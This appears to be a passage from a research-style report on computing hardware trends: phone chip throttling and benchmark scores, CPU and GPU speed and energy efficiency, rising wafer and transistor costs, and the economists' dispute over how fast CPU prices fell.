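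A phone can exceed its sustained limit for a while because its body absorbs some of the heat. Suppose a 200-gram phone draws 10 watts and gives off 5, so the other 5 watts warm the phone. If each gram takes 0.9 joules to warm by one degree, the phone warms by one degree every 36 seconds, or 15 degrees in nine minutes. The chip reaches its temperature limit sooner, because heat takes time to spread through the case. The phone then lowers the chip's clock speed, which is called throttling.

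Throttling reduces power by more than it reduces speed. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock, cutting both by 20% leaves 0.8³, or 51%, of the power. For the same reason, the last few hundred megahertz of a burst take a lot of energy for the speed they add.

A higher burst speed may add little to a phone chip's performance when all its cores are busy. Triggs (2026), in *Just how fast is the Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6?*, ran Geekbench 6 on Qualcomm's reference phone for its newest chip and compared the scores with those of the previous year's reference phone. The single-core score rose by 10%, about as much as the top clock speed, which rose from 4.6 to 5.0 GHz. The multi-core score rose by only 1.5%, within the margin of error, although the combined top clock speed of the eight cores rose by about 8%. Triggs suggests that heat and power limits held the chip back and notes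 that 5 GHz is a burst speed. A long game could slow the chip further.

Better cooling can raise sustained performance without changing the processor. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Benchmarks Reveal Speed of A20 Pro* (2026), Apple claims up to 40% better sustained performance for the iPhone 18 Pro than for its predecessor. Apple credits new chip packaging and a redesigned vapour chamber, a flat, sealed container that spreads heat as liquid inside it evaporates near the chip and condenses farther away. Apple promised up to 20% more CPU speed, so if the 40% figure applies to the CPU, about half of the sustained gain comes from the phone rather than a faster chip.

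### How far Android phones have caught up

Qualcomm's and MediaTek's flagship chips have improved faster than Apple's, but they started from a lower level. The growth rates below are based on Notebookcheck's Geekbench 5 single-core scores and each chip's announcement date.

| Maker | Chips | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 835 to 888 | 2016–2020 | 31% | 2.6 years |
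| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 888 to 8 Elite Gen 5 | 2020–2025 | 17% | 4.5 years |
| MediaTek | Dimensity 9000 to 9500 | 2021–2025 | 18% | 4.3 years |
| Google | Tensor to Tensor G5 | 2021–2025 | 12% | 6.2 years |

Apple's A10 was twice as fast as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 835, but the A19 was only 9% faster than the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. Qualcomm closed much of the gap in 2024, when it replaced cores based on Arm's designs with its own. The first phone chip with these cores, the Snapdragon 8 Elite, was 31% faster than its predecessor. Its top clock speed was also 31% higher, so the new cores did about the same amount of work per cycle.

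Apple extended its single-core lead again in 2026. In La Rocco's tests, the A19 Pro was 4% faster than the best-scoring phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, while the A20 Pro is 11% faster than the Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6. Qualcomm reports a 13% single-core gain, and La Rocco attributes about 8.5 percentage points of that to a higher clock speed alone. He suspects that the design of the cores is reaching its limits. The multi-core scores are almost equal, at 12,800 for Apple and 12,710 for Qualcomm. *I Tested The Newest Snapdragon Chip* (de Looper, 2026) concludes that Qualcomm is keeping pace with the iPhone 18 Pro, but these scores support that only for work that uses all the cores.

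Scores from reference phones may overstate how well Qualcomm's chip performs in commercial phones. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro storms Geekbench with near-5 GHz clocks* reports an early result, probably from a phone by the Chinese brand iQOO, of 3,434 for one core and 9,334 for all cores. These scores are 19% and 27% below those of La Rocco's reference phone, although unfinished software could explain some of the difference. The measured gain over the previous chip also depends on which phones are compared. La Rocco's reference phone beat an Honor phone with the previous Snapdragon by 23% in the multi-core test, while Triggs found almost no gain between two reference phones.

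MediaTek has also come close to Apple. A phone with its Dimensity 9500 scored 10,042 in a multi-core test by Notebookcheck, against 10,017 for the A19 Pro. The A19 Pro was still 24% faster in La Rocco's single-core results.

Google has stayed far behind. Its Tensor G5 of 2025 was only 3% faster on one core than Apple's A14 of 2020. The Tensor G6 of 2026 was 15% faster than the G5, but Apple's A20 Pro is 76% faster than the G6. Google has designed its chips mainly around AI features such as speech recognition and camera enhancements, as BGR notes. A flagship price or a recent manufacturing process doesn't guarantee a fast CPU. Samsung's 2 nm Exynos 2600 of 2026 is 4% slower on one core than Apple's 3 nm A18 Pro of 2024. Budget phones have even slower chips, so the trends here apply only to flagships.

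### Phone graphics

Phone GPUs have improved about twice as fast as phone CPU cores. AppleInsider compared the iPhone X of 2017 with the iPhone 14 Pro of 2022 on Geekbench 5:

| Measure | iPhone X | iPhone 14 Pro | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU score | 3,890 | 15,739 | ×4.0 | 32% |
| Multi-core CPU score | 2,144 | 5,317 | ×2.5 | 20% |
| Single-core CPU score | 906 | 1,880 | ×2.1 | 16% |
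| Transistors (billion) | 4.3 | 16 | ×3.7 | 30% |

GPU speed rose roughly in line with the transistor count. The number of GPU cores rose only from three to five, so each core must have become about 2.4 times as fast.

Growth has stayed near this rate over a longer period. A Reddit user's charts, reported by Notebookcheck, show a 1,250% gain in graphics performance from the iPhone 6S of 2015 to the iPhone 17 of 2025, or about 30% a year. The A20 Pro's GPU then scored 40% higher than the A19 Pro's. It has seven cores instead of six, which accounts for a 17% gain, and 50% more memory bandwidth. Qualcomm's gain in 2026 was smaller. Triggs measured 19% in an ordinary graphics test and 26% in one with ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light.

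A larger GPU can help a phone more than a faster-clocked one, because it can do the same work at lower voltage. Suppose a designer doubles the number of units but runs them at 60% of the old clock speed and 80% of the old voltage:

speed = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

power = 2 × 0.8² × 0.6 = 0.77

The GPU is 20% faster and uses 23% less power, but takes up twice the area. Some of the growth in phone graphics performance therefore comes from larger GPUs.

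Makers have used this option to different degrees. In *Snapdragon GPU Area Efficiency Slides*, Byrne found that, among 2022 flagship chips, Qualcomm and MediaTek had moved to bigger GPUs and overtaken the iPhone's. Apple had raised performance while keeping its GPU area constant, adjusted for the manufacturing process. In the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2, performance grew less than area, and Byrne infers that Qualcomm had lowered the GPU's clock to avoid overheating. MediaTek's Dimensity 9200 delivered more performance for its area because it had more arithmetic hardware, even though its new ray-tracing circuits were mostly idle.

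### Joining different versions of Geekbench

Geekbench's maker, Primate Labs, replaces its tests every few years, as SPEC does, so PC Watch had to convert the scores of the early iPhones. From Geekbench 4 to Geekbench 6, each new version shows faster growth for the same chips. In EveryMac's scores, the A13 of 2019 is 3.7 times as fast as the A8 of 2014 on Geekbench 4 and 4.2 times as fast on Geekbench 5. From the A13 to the A16 of 2022, speed rose by 12% a year on Geekbench 5 and 15% a year on Geekbench 6.

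Such errors affect the total much more than the growth rate. If four conversions had each inflated PC Watch's series by 15%, the true gain would be 220-fold instead of 385-fold, but annual growth would fall only from 42% to 37%, a far smaller change than the slowdown after 2021.

The newest version, Geekbench 7, was released in July 2026 and makes short comparisons harder. It has heavier tests and a new reference computer, and it uses several cores only for tasks that real apps also spread over several cores. Signal65's *Geekbench 7 Analysis and Early Results* (2026) ran versions 6 and 7 on four laptops. Single-core scores were lower in version 7, by about 9% on the AMD laptop, 14% on Apple's and 15% on Qualcomm's. Changes in multi-core scores ranged from a 2% fall to a 16% rise, so no single conversion factor works for every chip.

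Labeling a score with the wrong benchmark version can distort the trend. MacRumors attributed the A20 Pro's first CPU scores to Geekbench 7, but Notebookcheck lists the same scores under version 6.7. A reader who trusted the MacRumors label and corrected for the 14% drop in scores between versions on Apple's laptop would calculate a single-core gain of about 41% instead of 21%.

### Scores raised by matrix instructions

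A chip's Geekbench score can rise within the same major version when the benchmark starts using new instructions. Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) lets a CPU multiply blocks of numbers with a single instruction, much as a tensor core does in a GPU. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6.3* (2024) added SME to the machine-learning tests and states that chips with these instructions score higher than in earlier versions, while scores for other chips stay comparable. Apple's phone chips have had SME since the A18, so their lead over the A17 Pro on version 6.3 includes a gain that most apps don't get. Loading a web page, for example, involves little matrix multiplication, and many apps that do need it use the GPU or a separate AI unit.

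The effect on the overall score depends on how many tests use the instructions. If the score is a geometric mean of 16 equally weighted tests, doubling the speed of just one raises it by 4.4%, almost half a year's progress at 10% a year.

SME may also have inflated estimates of how much Apple has improved its cores. Notebookcheck reports a calculation by an X user that Apple's work per clock cycle rose 129% from 2016 to 2024, ending with the M4, a tablet and laptop chip that has SME. Geekbench 5 predates SME, and dividing its scores for the A10 and the A18 Pro by their clock speeds gives a rise of only 82%. The two calculations use different chips and tests, which may explain part of the gap, but Geekbench 5 is the safer guide to how much faster existing apps run.

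## How do the three kinds of chip compare on the same measures?

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is three to four times as fast as the largest server CPUs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 15 to 33 times as fast in the matrix multiplication that AI relies on, depending on the number format. Phone cores run a single program about as fast as desktop cores do, while using much less power.

### Peak speed in CPUs and GPUs

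CPUs were catching up with GPUs until tensor cores became common. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) covers 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since 2000. A CPU's peak FP32 performance was usually about a tenth of a GPU's. But Intel's Xeon Platinum 9282, a 2019 server CPU, reached more than half the peak of Nvidia's V100, the fastest GPU in the data.

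The CPU's peak follows from a formula that AMD also gives for its server chips:

peak = cores × clock speed × operations per cycle

The Xeon 9282 has 56 cores with a base clock of 2.6 GHz. Each core has two units that each work on 16 FP32 numbers at once, and a multiply-add counts as two operations, so a core does 2 × 16 × 2 = 64 operations per cycle. For the whole chip, that gives 9.3 TFLOP/s, compared with about 15 for the V100. Sun and colleagues credit the narrower gap to these wide units, along with extra cores and higher clocks. CPU designers had partly adopted the GPU's method of applying one instruction to many numbers.

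The comparison favors the CPU in two ways. Sun and colleagues count the Xeon 9282's two dies, which share a package, as one chip, but they count only one of the chips on graphics cards that carry two. They also leave out tensor cores, which the V100 already had. With them, the V100 reached 120 TFLOP/s in FP16, 13 times the Xeon's peak.

More recent chips show how much the gap depends on the type of arithmetic. All figures are in TFLOP/s, without sparsity.

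| Arithmetic | Server CPU (2024) | Nvidia B300 (2025) | Nvidia Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 16.4 (EPYC 9965) | 1.25 | 33 |
| FP32, ordinary units | 32.8 (EPYC 9965) | 75 | 130 |
| 16-bit matrices | 262 (Xeon 6980P) | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit matrices | 524 (Xeon 6980P, integers) | 4,500 | 17,500 |

The GPU figures come from Nvidia. heise online measured 32.8 TFLOP/s in FP64 on a pair of EPYC chips, or 16.4 each (*AMD Epyc 9005 server CPU*), and the same units handle twice as many FP32 numbers. The Xeon figures are calculated. Xeon 6 cores have matrix units, and oleotiger1, a user on Intel's forum, cites Intel documents that give 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle for each core of an earlier Xeon with such units. At that rate, 128 cores at 2.0 GHz would reach 262 TFLOP/s.

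In FP32, Rubin is four times as fast as the EPYC 9965. It is three times as fast as AMD's 256-core server CPU of 2026 (AMD, *Agentic AI*, 2026) if each core in that chip is as fast as one in the EPYC 9965. The V100 was about 1.6 times as fast as the Xeon 9282, so the gap has widened again, but it is still far smaller than the tenfold gap that used to be normal.

The gap is much larger in matrix arithmetic, even though CPUs now have matrix units too. Matrix units make a Xeon core 16 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as it is in FP32, while tensor cores make the B300 30 times as fast. But in FP64, the EPYC is 13 times as fast as the B300, because Nvidia removed most of that GPU's FP64 circuits.

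GPU peak figures also assume the boost clock, whereas the EPYC's 13.8 TFLOP/s in FP64 is calculated at its base clock. In heise online's test the chip ran faster than that, so its measured throughput was 19% higher. In real programs the CPU may therefore be somewhat closer to the GPU than the table suggests.

### One core in a phone, a laptop and a desktop

The single-core scores in this table are Notebookcheck's and all come from Geekbench 5.5.

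| Chip | Used in | Single-core score | Top clock (GHz) | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 (2025) | laptops | 2,974 | 4.61 | 645 |
| Apple A19 (2025) | phones | 2,635 | 4.26 | 619 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 (2025) | phones | 2,428 | 4.60 | 528 |
| Apple M1 (2020) | laptops | 1,730 | 3.22 | 537 |
| Apple A14 (2020) | phones | 1,589 | 3.10 | 512 |

Fast desktop chips from Intel and AMD score roughly 2,300 to 2,600 on this version, about the same as the two newest phone chips in the table. They need clock speeds of nearly 6 GHz to reach those scores, so they get only 400 to 450 points per GHz.

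Apple's laptop chips are only slightly faster than its phone chips on a single core. The M5 is 13% faster than the A19, with an 8% higher clock speed. In 2020 the M1 was 9% faster than the A14, with a 4% higher clock speed. Apple uses closely related cores in both kinds of chip, so a laptop's main advantages are that it has more cores and can run them at full speed for longer.

The chips differ much more in power use than in speed. A desktop core at its top clock typically draws a few tens of watts, and a phone core less than about ten. With all cores busy, a phone chip draws about 5 watts, a laptop chip like the M5 perhaps 20 to 30, and a fast desktop chip over 200.

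Much of this comes from the higher voltage that the highest clock speeds need. Suppose a desktop core runs at 5.8 GHz and 1.4 volts, and a phone core reaches the same speed at 4.26 GHz and 1.1 volts. If both have the same capacitance, the phone core's share of the desktop core's power is

(4.26 / 5.8) × (1.1 / 1.4)² = 0.45

A core that does more work per cycle also has more circuits to switch, which cancels part of the saving.

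The largest server CPUs give each core even less power than a laptop does. The EPYC 9965 is rated at 500 watts, according to AIwire's *AMD Launches 5th Gen AMD EPYC CPUs with Up to 192 Cores* (2024). That is 2.6 watts for each of its 192 cores, including their share of the memory and input/output circuits. The base clock is therefore low, at 2.25 GHz.

### Energy efficiency

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations per unit of energy doubles about every 1.57 years. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey based it on six decades of data, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years from 2000 onwards, which *Sustainable Computing* (2022) attributes partly to the end of Dennard scaling. Efficiency rises 83-fold in ten years at the old rate but only 14-fold at the new one.

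| Efficiency measured | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at peak load (Koomey) | 1950s–2010 | 55% | 1.57 years |
| The same, revised (Koomey) | from 2000 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Best supercomputers (Prieto and colleagues) | 2008–2023 | 35% | 2.29 years |
| GPUs of all classes (Sun and colleagues) | 2000–2019 | 19–26% | 3–4 years |
| Top Nvidia datacentre GPUs, FP16 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.57 years |

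The supercomputer figure comes from *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024). Many of these machines combine CPUs and GPUs, and their rankings use measured FP64 speed instead of theoretical peaks. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that efficiency rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. It attributes part of the improvement after 2019 to GPUs, but finds little progress in the most recent lists.

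The rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for top GPUs is as high as Koomey's original one, and two to three times as high as Sun and colleagues' rate for GPUs. The main reason is that their FP16 series starts with ordinary FP32 units and ends with tensor cores. Nvidia's C870 of 2007 had a peak of 0.35 TFLOP/s at 171 watts, or 2.0 billion FLOP/s per watt. The B300 reaches 2,045 billion per watt with its tensor cores, but only 68 billion in ordinary FP32. The thousandfold gain therefore has two parts:

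same arithmetic, ordinary FP32: 68 / 2.0 = 34

switch to FP16 tensor cores: 2,045 / 68 = 30

A 34-fold gain in 18 years is a doubling every 3.5 years, which is in the middle of Sun and colleagues' range, so the two studies agree about ordinary arithmetic. The other factor of 30 came from switching from ordinary units to tensor cores, which is a real saving for AI, but Nvidia can't make that switch again.

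Most of the gain in ordinary arithmetic came early. The V100 of 2017 delivered about 50 billion FP32 operations per second per watt, and the B300, eight years later, is only about 37% better. That is 4% a year, slow enough to count as the end of the trend by the ten-year standard. However, this calculation uses rated power, and a GPU may draw less than that when its tensor cores are idle.

Server CPUs have nearly caught up with GPUs in FP32 operations per watt. The EPYC 9965 delivers 66 billion operations per second per watt, nearly the same as the B300. The B300's power rating includes its built-in memory, while the EPYC's excludes its memory modules, so the GPU is probably still somewhat ahead. The B300 is about four times as efficient as the Xeon 6980P in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, but the EPYC is almost 30 times as efficient as the B300 in FP64.

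For everyday server work, the best evidence on CPUs comes from SPEC Power, a benchmark that measures a server's efficiency at loads from zero to 100%. *16 Years of SPEC Power* (Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues, 2024) analysed 676 results and found that efficiency was still rising, but so was power use. Average power per processor at full load rose from 119 watts in systems up to 2010 to 303 watts in those since 2022.

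Using more cores at lower clocks makes a CPU more efficient. In Tröpgen and colleagues' data, a server with AMD's 128-core EPYC 9754 chips did 31,634 operations per second per watt, and one with Intel's 60-core Xeon 8490H did 15,112, although the chips had almost the same rated power. AMD's more advanced manufacturing process also helped. Tests that didn't measure power suggest that AMD's efficiency lead would be smaller in floating-point work, where its server was 1.5 times as fast rather than twice as fast.

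AMD's own chips show the same effect. The EPYC 9965 has 192 compact cores, and the EPYC 9755 has 128 larger ones. Both are rated at 500 watts, but heise online measured 25% higher FP64 speed on the 9965. Part of the difference comes from the compact cores being made on a newer process.

Koomey's law describes computers at full load, but most computers spend much of their time doing little. An idle server used 70% of its full-load power in 2006 and only 16% in 2017, according to Tröpgen and colleagues, though the share had risen to 26% by 2024. Cutting idle power can raise efficiency faster than improving the circuits. AMD reported that its laptop chips became 31.7 times as efficient in typical use between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Such gains shrink once idle power is low, because there is little left to save.

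### Speed gained from added transistors

One way to measure how well a chip uses extra transistors is to divide the logarithm of its speed gain by the logarithm of the increase in transistors. A result of 1 means that doubling the transistors doubles the speed, and 0.5 means that doubling them raises the speed by only 41%.

Nvidia's RTX 3090 of 2020 is about 5.4 times as fast in games as its GTX 590 of 2011, and its chip has about 9.4 times as many transistors:

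ln 5.4 / ln 9.4 = 0.75

By this calculation, game speed has grown about three quarters as much as the number of transistors, measured on a logarithmic scale. But the GTX 590 card has two chips, and the factor of 9.4 counts only one. Compared with both chips together, the RTX 3090 has 4.7 times as many transistors, and the ratio of speed growth to transistor growth rises to 1.09. That is probably too high, because two chips rarely run a game twice as fast as one. If the pair was 1.6 times as fast as a single chip, comparing single chips gives ln 8.6 / ln 9.4, or 0.96, which means game speed has grown almost in proportion to the number of transistors.

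A similar calculation for CPUs depends on whether the work can use all the cores. AMD's largest server CPU went from 19.2 billion transistors in 2017 to about 90 billion in 2022. Database Architects' figures imply that total throughput rose 5.7-fold, while the speed of each core rose 1.9-fold. AppleInsider's comparison of the iPhone X and the iPhone 14 Pro allows a fairer test, because it covers a CPU and a GPU on the same chip.

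| Comparison | Transistors | Speed | Ratio of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD server CPU, all cores (2017–2022) | ×4.7 | ×5.7 | 1.13 |
| AMD server CPU, one core | ×4.7 | ×1.9 | 0.42 |
| iPhone GPU (2017–2022) | ×3.7 | ×4.0 | 1.06 |
| iPhone CPU, all cores | ×3.7 | ×2.5 | 0.69 |
| iPhone CPU, one core | ×3.7 | ×2.1 | 0.56 |

The values for one core are close to 0.5, the value in Pollack's rule. The server CPU's value for all cores is as high as a GPU's, but it assumes that the cores never wait for shared memory. The iPhone figures use the transistor count of the whole chip, since Apple doesn't publish separate counts for the CPU and GPU.

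Ratios above 1 also show that extra transistors weren't the only source of speed. GPU clock speeds tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, while peak speed rose 46-fold from the C870 to the fastest GPUs in Sun and colleagues' data, which reached about 16 TFLOP/s. On a logarithmic scale, the tripled clock accounts for only 29% of that gain (ln 3 / ln 46), and additional arithmetic units account for most of the rest. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate the role of higher clocks when they call them the most important factor in GPU progress.

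GPUs can use so many units because their work usually consists of many independent calculations. A 4K image has 8.3 million pixels, and a program can calculate the colour of most of them without knowing the others. The RTX 3090 has 10,496 FP32 units, or one for about every 790 pixels. If Nvidia doubled the number of units, each would still have about 395 pixels. Multiplying large matrices can be divided up in the same way, since each number in the result can be calculated separately.

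This independence also saves transistors. A GPU programmer has already divided the work into independent threads, so the chip needs fewer circuits to find instructions that can run together. Nvidia's GPUs apply each instruction to 32 threads at once, so 32 calculations share one set of control circuits. When a group of threads waits for data from memory, the GPU switches to another group, so it depends less on large caches than a CPU does.

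The same design makes a GPU slow at many of the tasks that CPUs do well. If half of the 32 threads take one side of a branch and half take the other, the GPU runs both sides in turn, with half of its units idle each time. A program with only one thread would use one unit in 32 and leave the rest of the GPU idle. Adding units wouldn't make such a program faster, and by Amdahl's law the same is true of the sequential part of any larger program.

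## Is computing still getting cheaper?

The cost of a transistor has almost stopped falling, but buyers of AI chips still get about 40% more peak speed per dollar each year. CPUs improve more slowly by this measure, and economists disagree about how much. Their estimates of how fast CPU prices fell around 2012, after adjusting for better performance, range from 3.5% to 42% a year.

### The cost of a transistor

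Flamm calculates the cost of a transistor from two quantities:

cost per transistor = cost per mm² of good silicon ÷ transistors per mm²

Higher transistor density makes each transistor cheaper only if density rises faster than the cost of good silicon, the part of the wafer that yields working chips.

Computing got much cheaper until the early 2000s because each new process halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose by only 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998. If that cost stays constant, halving the area every three years lowers the cost of a transistor by 21% a year, and halving it every two years lowers it by 29%. Chipmakers kept silicon costs down partly by occasionally moving to larger wafers. The last increase, to a diameter of 300 mm, came around 2002. The industry expected 450 mm wafers to follow about ten years later, but chipmakers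 never adopted them.

Recent wafer prices show that the cost of a transistor is barely falling anymore. A 3 nm wafer from TSMC costs around $20,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025). A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so the silicon costs about $0.28 per mm². Xiaomi's XRING 01 has 174 million transistors per mm², and at that density a billion transistors cost about $1.63.

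TrendForce cites conflicting reports on how much more 2 nm wafers cost than 3 nm wafers, with one putting the difference at 10% to 20% and the other at more than 50%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* mentions a price of $30,000 per wafer and a 15% increase in density.

| Process | Wafer price | Price per mm² | Density (million per mm²) | Cost per billion transistors | Change |
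|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | $20,000 | $0.28 | 174 | $1.63 | |
| 2 nm, 10% premium | $22,000 | $0.31 | 200 | $1.56 | −4% |
| 2 nm, 20% premium | $24,000 | $0.34 | 200 | $1.70 | +4% |
| 2 nm, 50% premium | $30,000 | $0.42 | 200 | $2.12 | +30% |

A new process used to halve this cost, but now the cost hardly changes, even at the lower reported prices. The table also excludes the cost of defects, and this favours the newer process. If 90% of the 3 nm silicon were usable but only 80% of the 2 nm silicon, the cost of a 2 nm transistor would rise by another 12.5% relative to a 3 nm one.

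Older processes are getting more expensive too. TrendForce reports that TSMC planned to raise its prices for 3 nm to 7 nm wafers by single-digit percentages in 2026, so customers can't count on getting cheaper transistors by waiting. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports a rumoured price for A16, the TSMC process that moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, that is 50% above the $30,000 for 2 nm. A16 fits 7% to 10% more transistors in the same area, so each transistor would cost 36% to 40% more. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, so all of these figures are uncertain.

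### Is Moore's law dead because wafers cost too much?

In October 2025, Dan Hutcheson, a TechInsights analyst who had championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, declared it dead. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that wafer cost per unit of area now rises faster than density because manufacturing has become so complex. By the figures above, he is right about the 2 nm process if its wafers cost over 15% more than 3 nm wafers.

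Jensen Huang made a similar argument when he called the law dead in 2022. When reporters asked about the high prices of Nvidia's new graphics cards, he said that wafers had become much more expensive and that chips would no longer keep getting cheaper. Huang was defending his own company's prices, so his word alone is weak evidence, but other sources support his claim. *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* (Sims) mentions an analysis suggesting that the cost per transistor hasn't fallen for over a decade.

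Hutcheson adds that the old Moore's law has been replaced by a new one, in which chipmakers use better manufacturing to make chips more valuable instead of cheaper. He cites the growing demand for AI as evidence. Google's Gemini models processed 9.7 trillion tokens in April 2024 and 480 trillion in April 2025. This shows that customers want much more computing, but demand can grow just as fast when prices don't fall. The new law also leaves out the part of Moore's argument about cost, so it can't be used to determine whether computing is getting cheaper.

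Intel long maintained that transistors were still getting cheaper. In 2015 it told investors that its cost per mm² of silicon had risen 2.5-fold since 2002, but that the area of a transistor had shrunk to 4% of its former size. By Intel's figures, the cost per transistor fell by 89% in twelve years, or about 17% a year. In a September 2017 presentation, Intel said that Moore's law was not dead.

Flamm gives good reasons to doubt Intel's figures. Three years earlier, Intel had shown investors a different history of the same processes:

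| Intel process | First products | Yearly fall in cost per transistor, 2012 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 32% | 12% |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 30% | 16% |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 28% | 18% |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 18% | 14% |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 18% | 13% |
| 14 nm | 2014 | | 19% |

The decline slows in the first version but speeds up at the end in the second. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from the density of its actual chips to a theoretical density that leaves out some of the space used by wiring. Intel also forecast a fall of 21% a year for its next process, which arrived two years late. Even if the forecast cost was right, the delay reduced the yearly fall to 9.7%. As of 2020, Flamm had found no public claim from Intel since September 2017 that its transistors were still getting cheaper.

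A Samsung marketing director said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen with the 14 nm process and would keep rising. Nvidia and AMD, which pay other companies to make their chips, skipped the 20 nm generation and kept their GPUs on a 28 nm process for five years.

Intel and its critics may both have been right about their own costs, because new processes favour companies that make huge numbers of the same chip. Printing a chip requires a set of masks, the stencils for its circuit pattern. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001, while a set for a 14 nm chip cost $10 million to $18 million. A $14 million set adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer if it is spread over 5,000 wafers, but only $140 if it is spread over 100,000. Flamm estimates that processing a 14 nm wafer cost between about $6,200 and $10,000, so masks could add a quarter or more to a small company's costs and almost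 nothing to Intel's.

For the most expensive chips, however, the cost of transistors is a small part of the price. At $0.28 per mm², a GPU die of 800 mm² costs $226, or about $500 if only 45% of the dies work. Nvidia's H100 has a die of about this size, and customers paid around $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. The rest covers memory, packaging, design and profit. Finding out whether computing is getting cheaper for buyers therefore requires looking at prices.

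### Why the official CPU index barely fell

The CPU component of the US government's Producer Price Index, which tracks the prices American producers charge, fell by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. An index by three economists, which corrects for improvements in performance, fell by 43% a year over the same period, according to NBER's *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015). After five years, a CPU of a given quality would have cost 66% of its original price at the official rate and 6% at the economists' rate.

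*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017), the final version of their work, has slightly different figures. From 2009 to 2013, the official index fell by 6% a year and their index fell by 42% a year.

The official index used the matched-model method, which compares the prices of products on sale in both periods. Suppose Intel sells a CPU for $300, and a year later introduces one that is 40% faster at the same price. If it also cuts the price of the old CPU to $214, so that both offer the same speed per dollar, the index falls 29%. But if Intel leaves the old CPU at $300, the index doesn't change, because the old CPU is the only one on sale in both periods, even though buyers can now get 40% more speed for the same money.

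Intel became less likely to cut a desktop CPU's list price soon after introducing it. It cut the price within a year for every CPU introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Byrne and colleagues can't tell whether Intel really charged more for older CPUs or gave large customers secret discounts. Either way, the list prices of older CPUs no longer reflected how much cheaper computing had become.

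Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then asks how much the price of a given quality has changed. They took Intel's list prices for the desktop CPUs with published SPEC scores, just over half of the total, and used only the prices from each CPU's first year on sale. For every pair of consecutive years they fitted the equation

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second)

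Here b measures how much more a faster CPU costs, and d measures how the price of a CPU of the same speed changes. Between 2011 and 2012, d was −0.45, so the price for a given speed fell by 36% (e^(−0.45) ≈ 0.64).

### Flamm's evidence for a slowdown

Flamm used the same kind of Intel price lists and found that the decline in CPU prices had almost stopped. In his index, prices fell by 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004 and by 35% a year from 2006 to the start of 2009. From November 2010 to July 2014, they fell by only 3.5% a year.

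The two analyses differ in three ways. Flamm included all desktop CPUs on Intel's lists, not just those with SPEC scores. He used prices from a CPU's whole time on sale instead of only its first year. And he measured quality by technical features, such as clock speed, core count, cache size and power consumption, instead of SPEC scores.

Byrne and colleagues also calculated their index in other ways, which shows how much the last two choices matter.

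| Yearly change in CPU prices | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| SPEC scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Technical features, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |

All five indexes agree until 2004, while Intel was still cutting its prices regularly and clock speeds were still rising. After that they diverge, and the largest cause is how they measure quality. Byrne and colleagues argue that measuring quality by technical features misses much of the progress. When they measured it that way, the quality of Intel's CPUs hardly improved from 2004 to 2010 and didn't improve at all from 2010 to 2013. This closely followed clock speed, although SPEC scores kept rising.

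Flamm replies that features also affect what a CPU costs to make, so an index that leaves them out can mistake a change in costs for a change in price. He demonstrates this with an invented market in which the price of a CPU of given quality falls by $10, but a calculation that uses only speed gives a fall of $75. The example proves that this error is possible, but the size of the error depends on the numbers Flamm chose. He also shows that a few features, together with the chip's basic design, predict 99% of the variation in SPEC scores. A calculation based on features can therefore capture progress if it takes the design into account, but the version by Byrne and colleagues did not.

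However, taking the design into account hides much of the gain from new products, as the official index does. Flamm compares each price list with the next and lets every chip design have its own price level. If Intel introduces a faster design at the old price, the calculation treats the low price for its speed as a property of that design, not as a fall in prices. From late 2010 to mid-2014, a simple matched-model index based on Flamm's data fell by 2.3% a year, only slightly more than his hedonic index.

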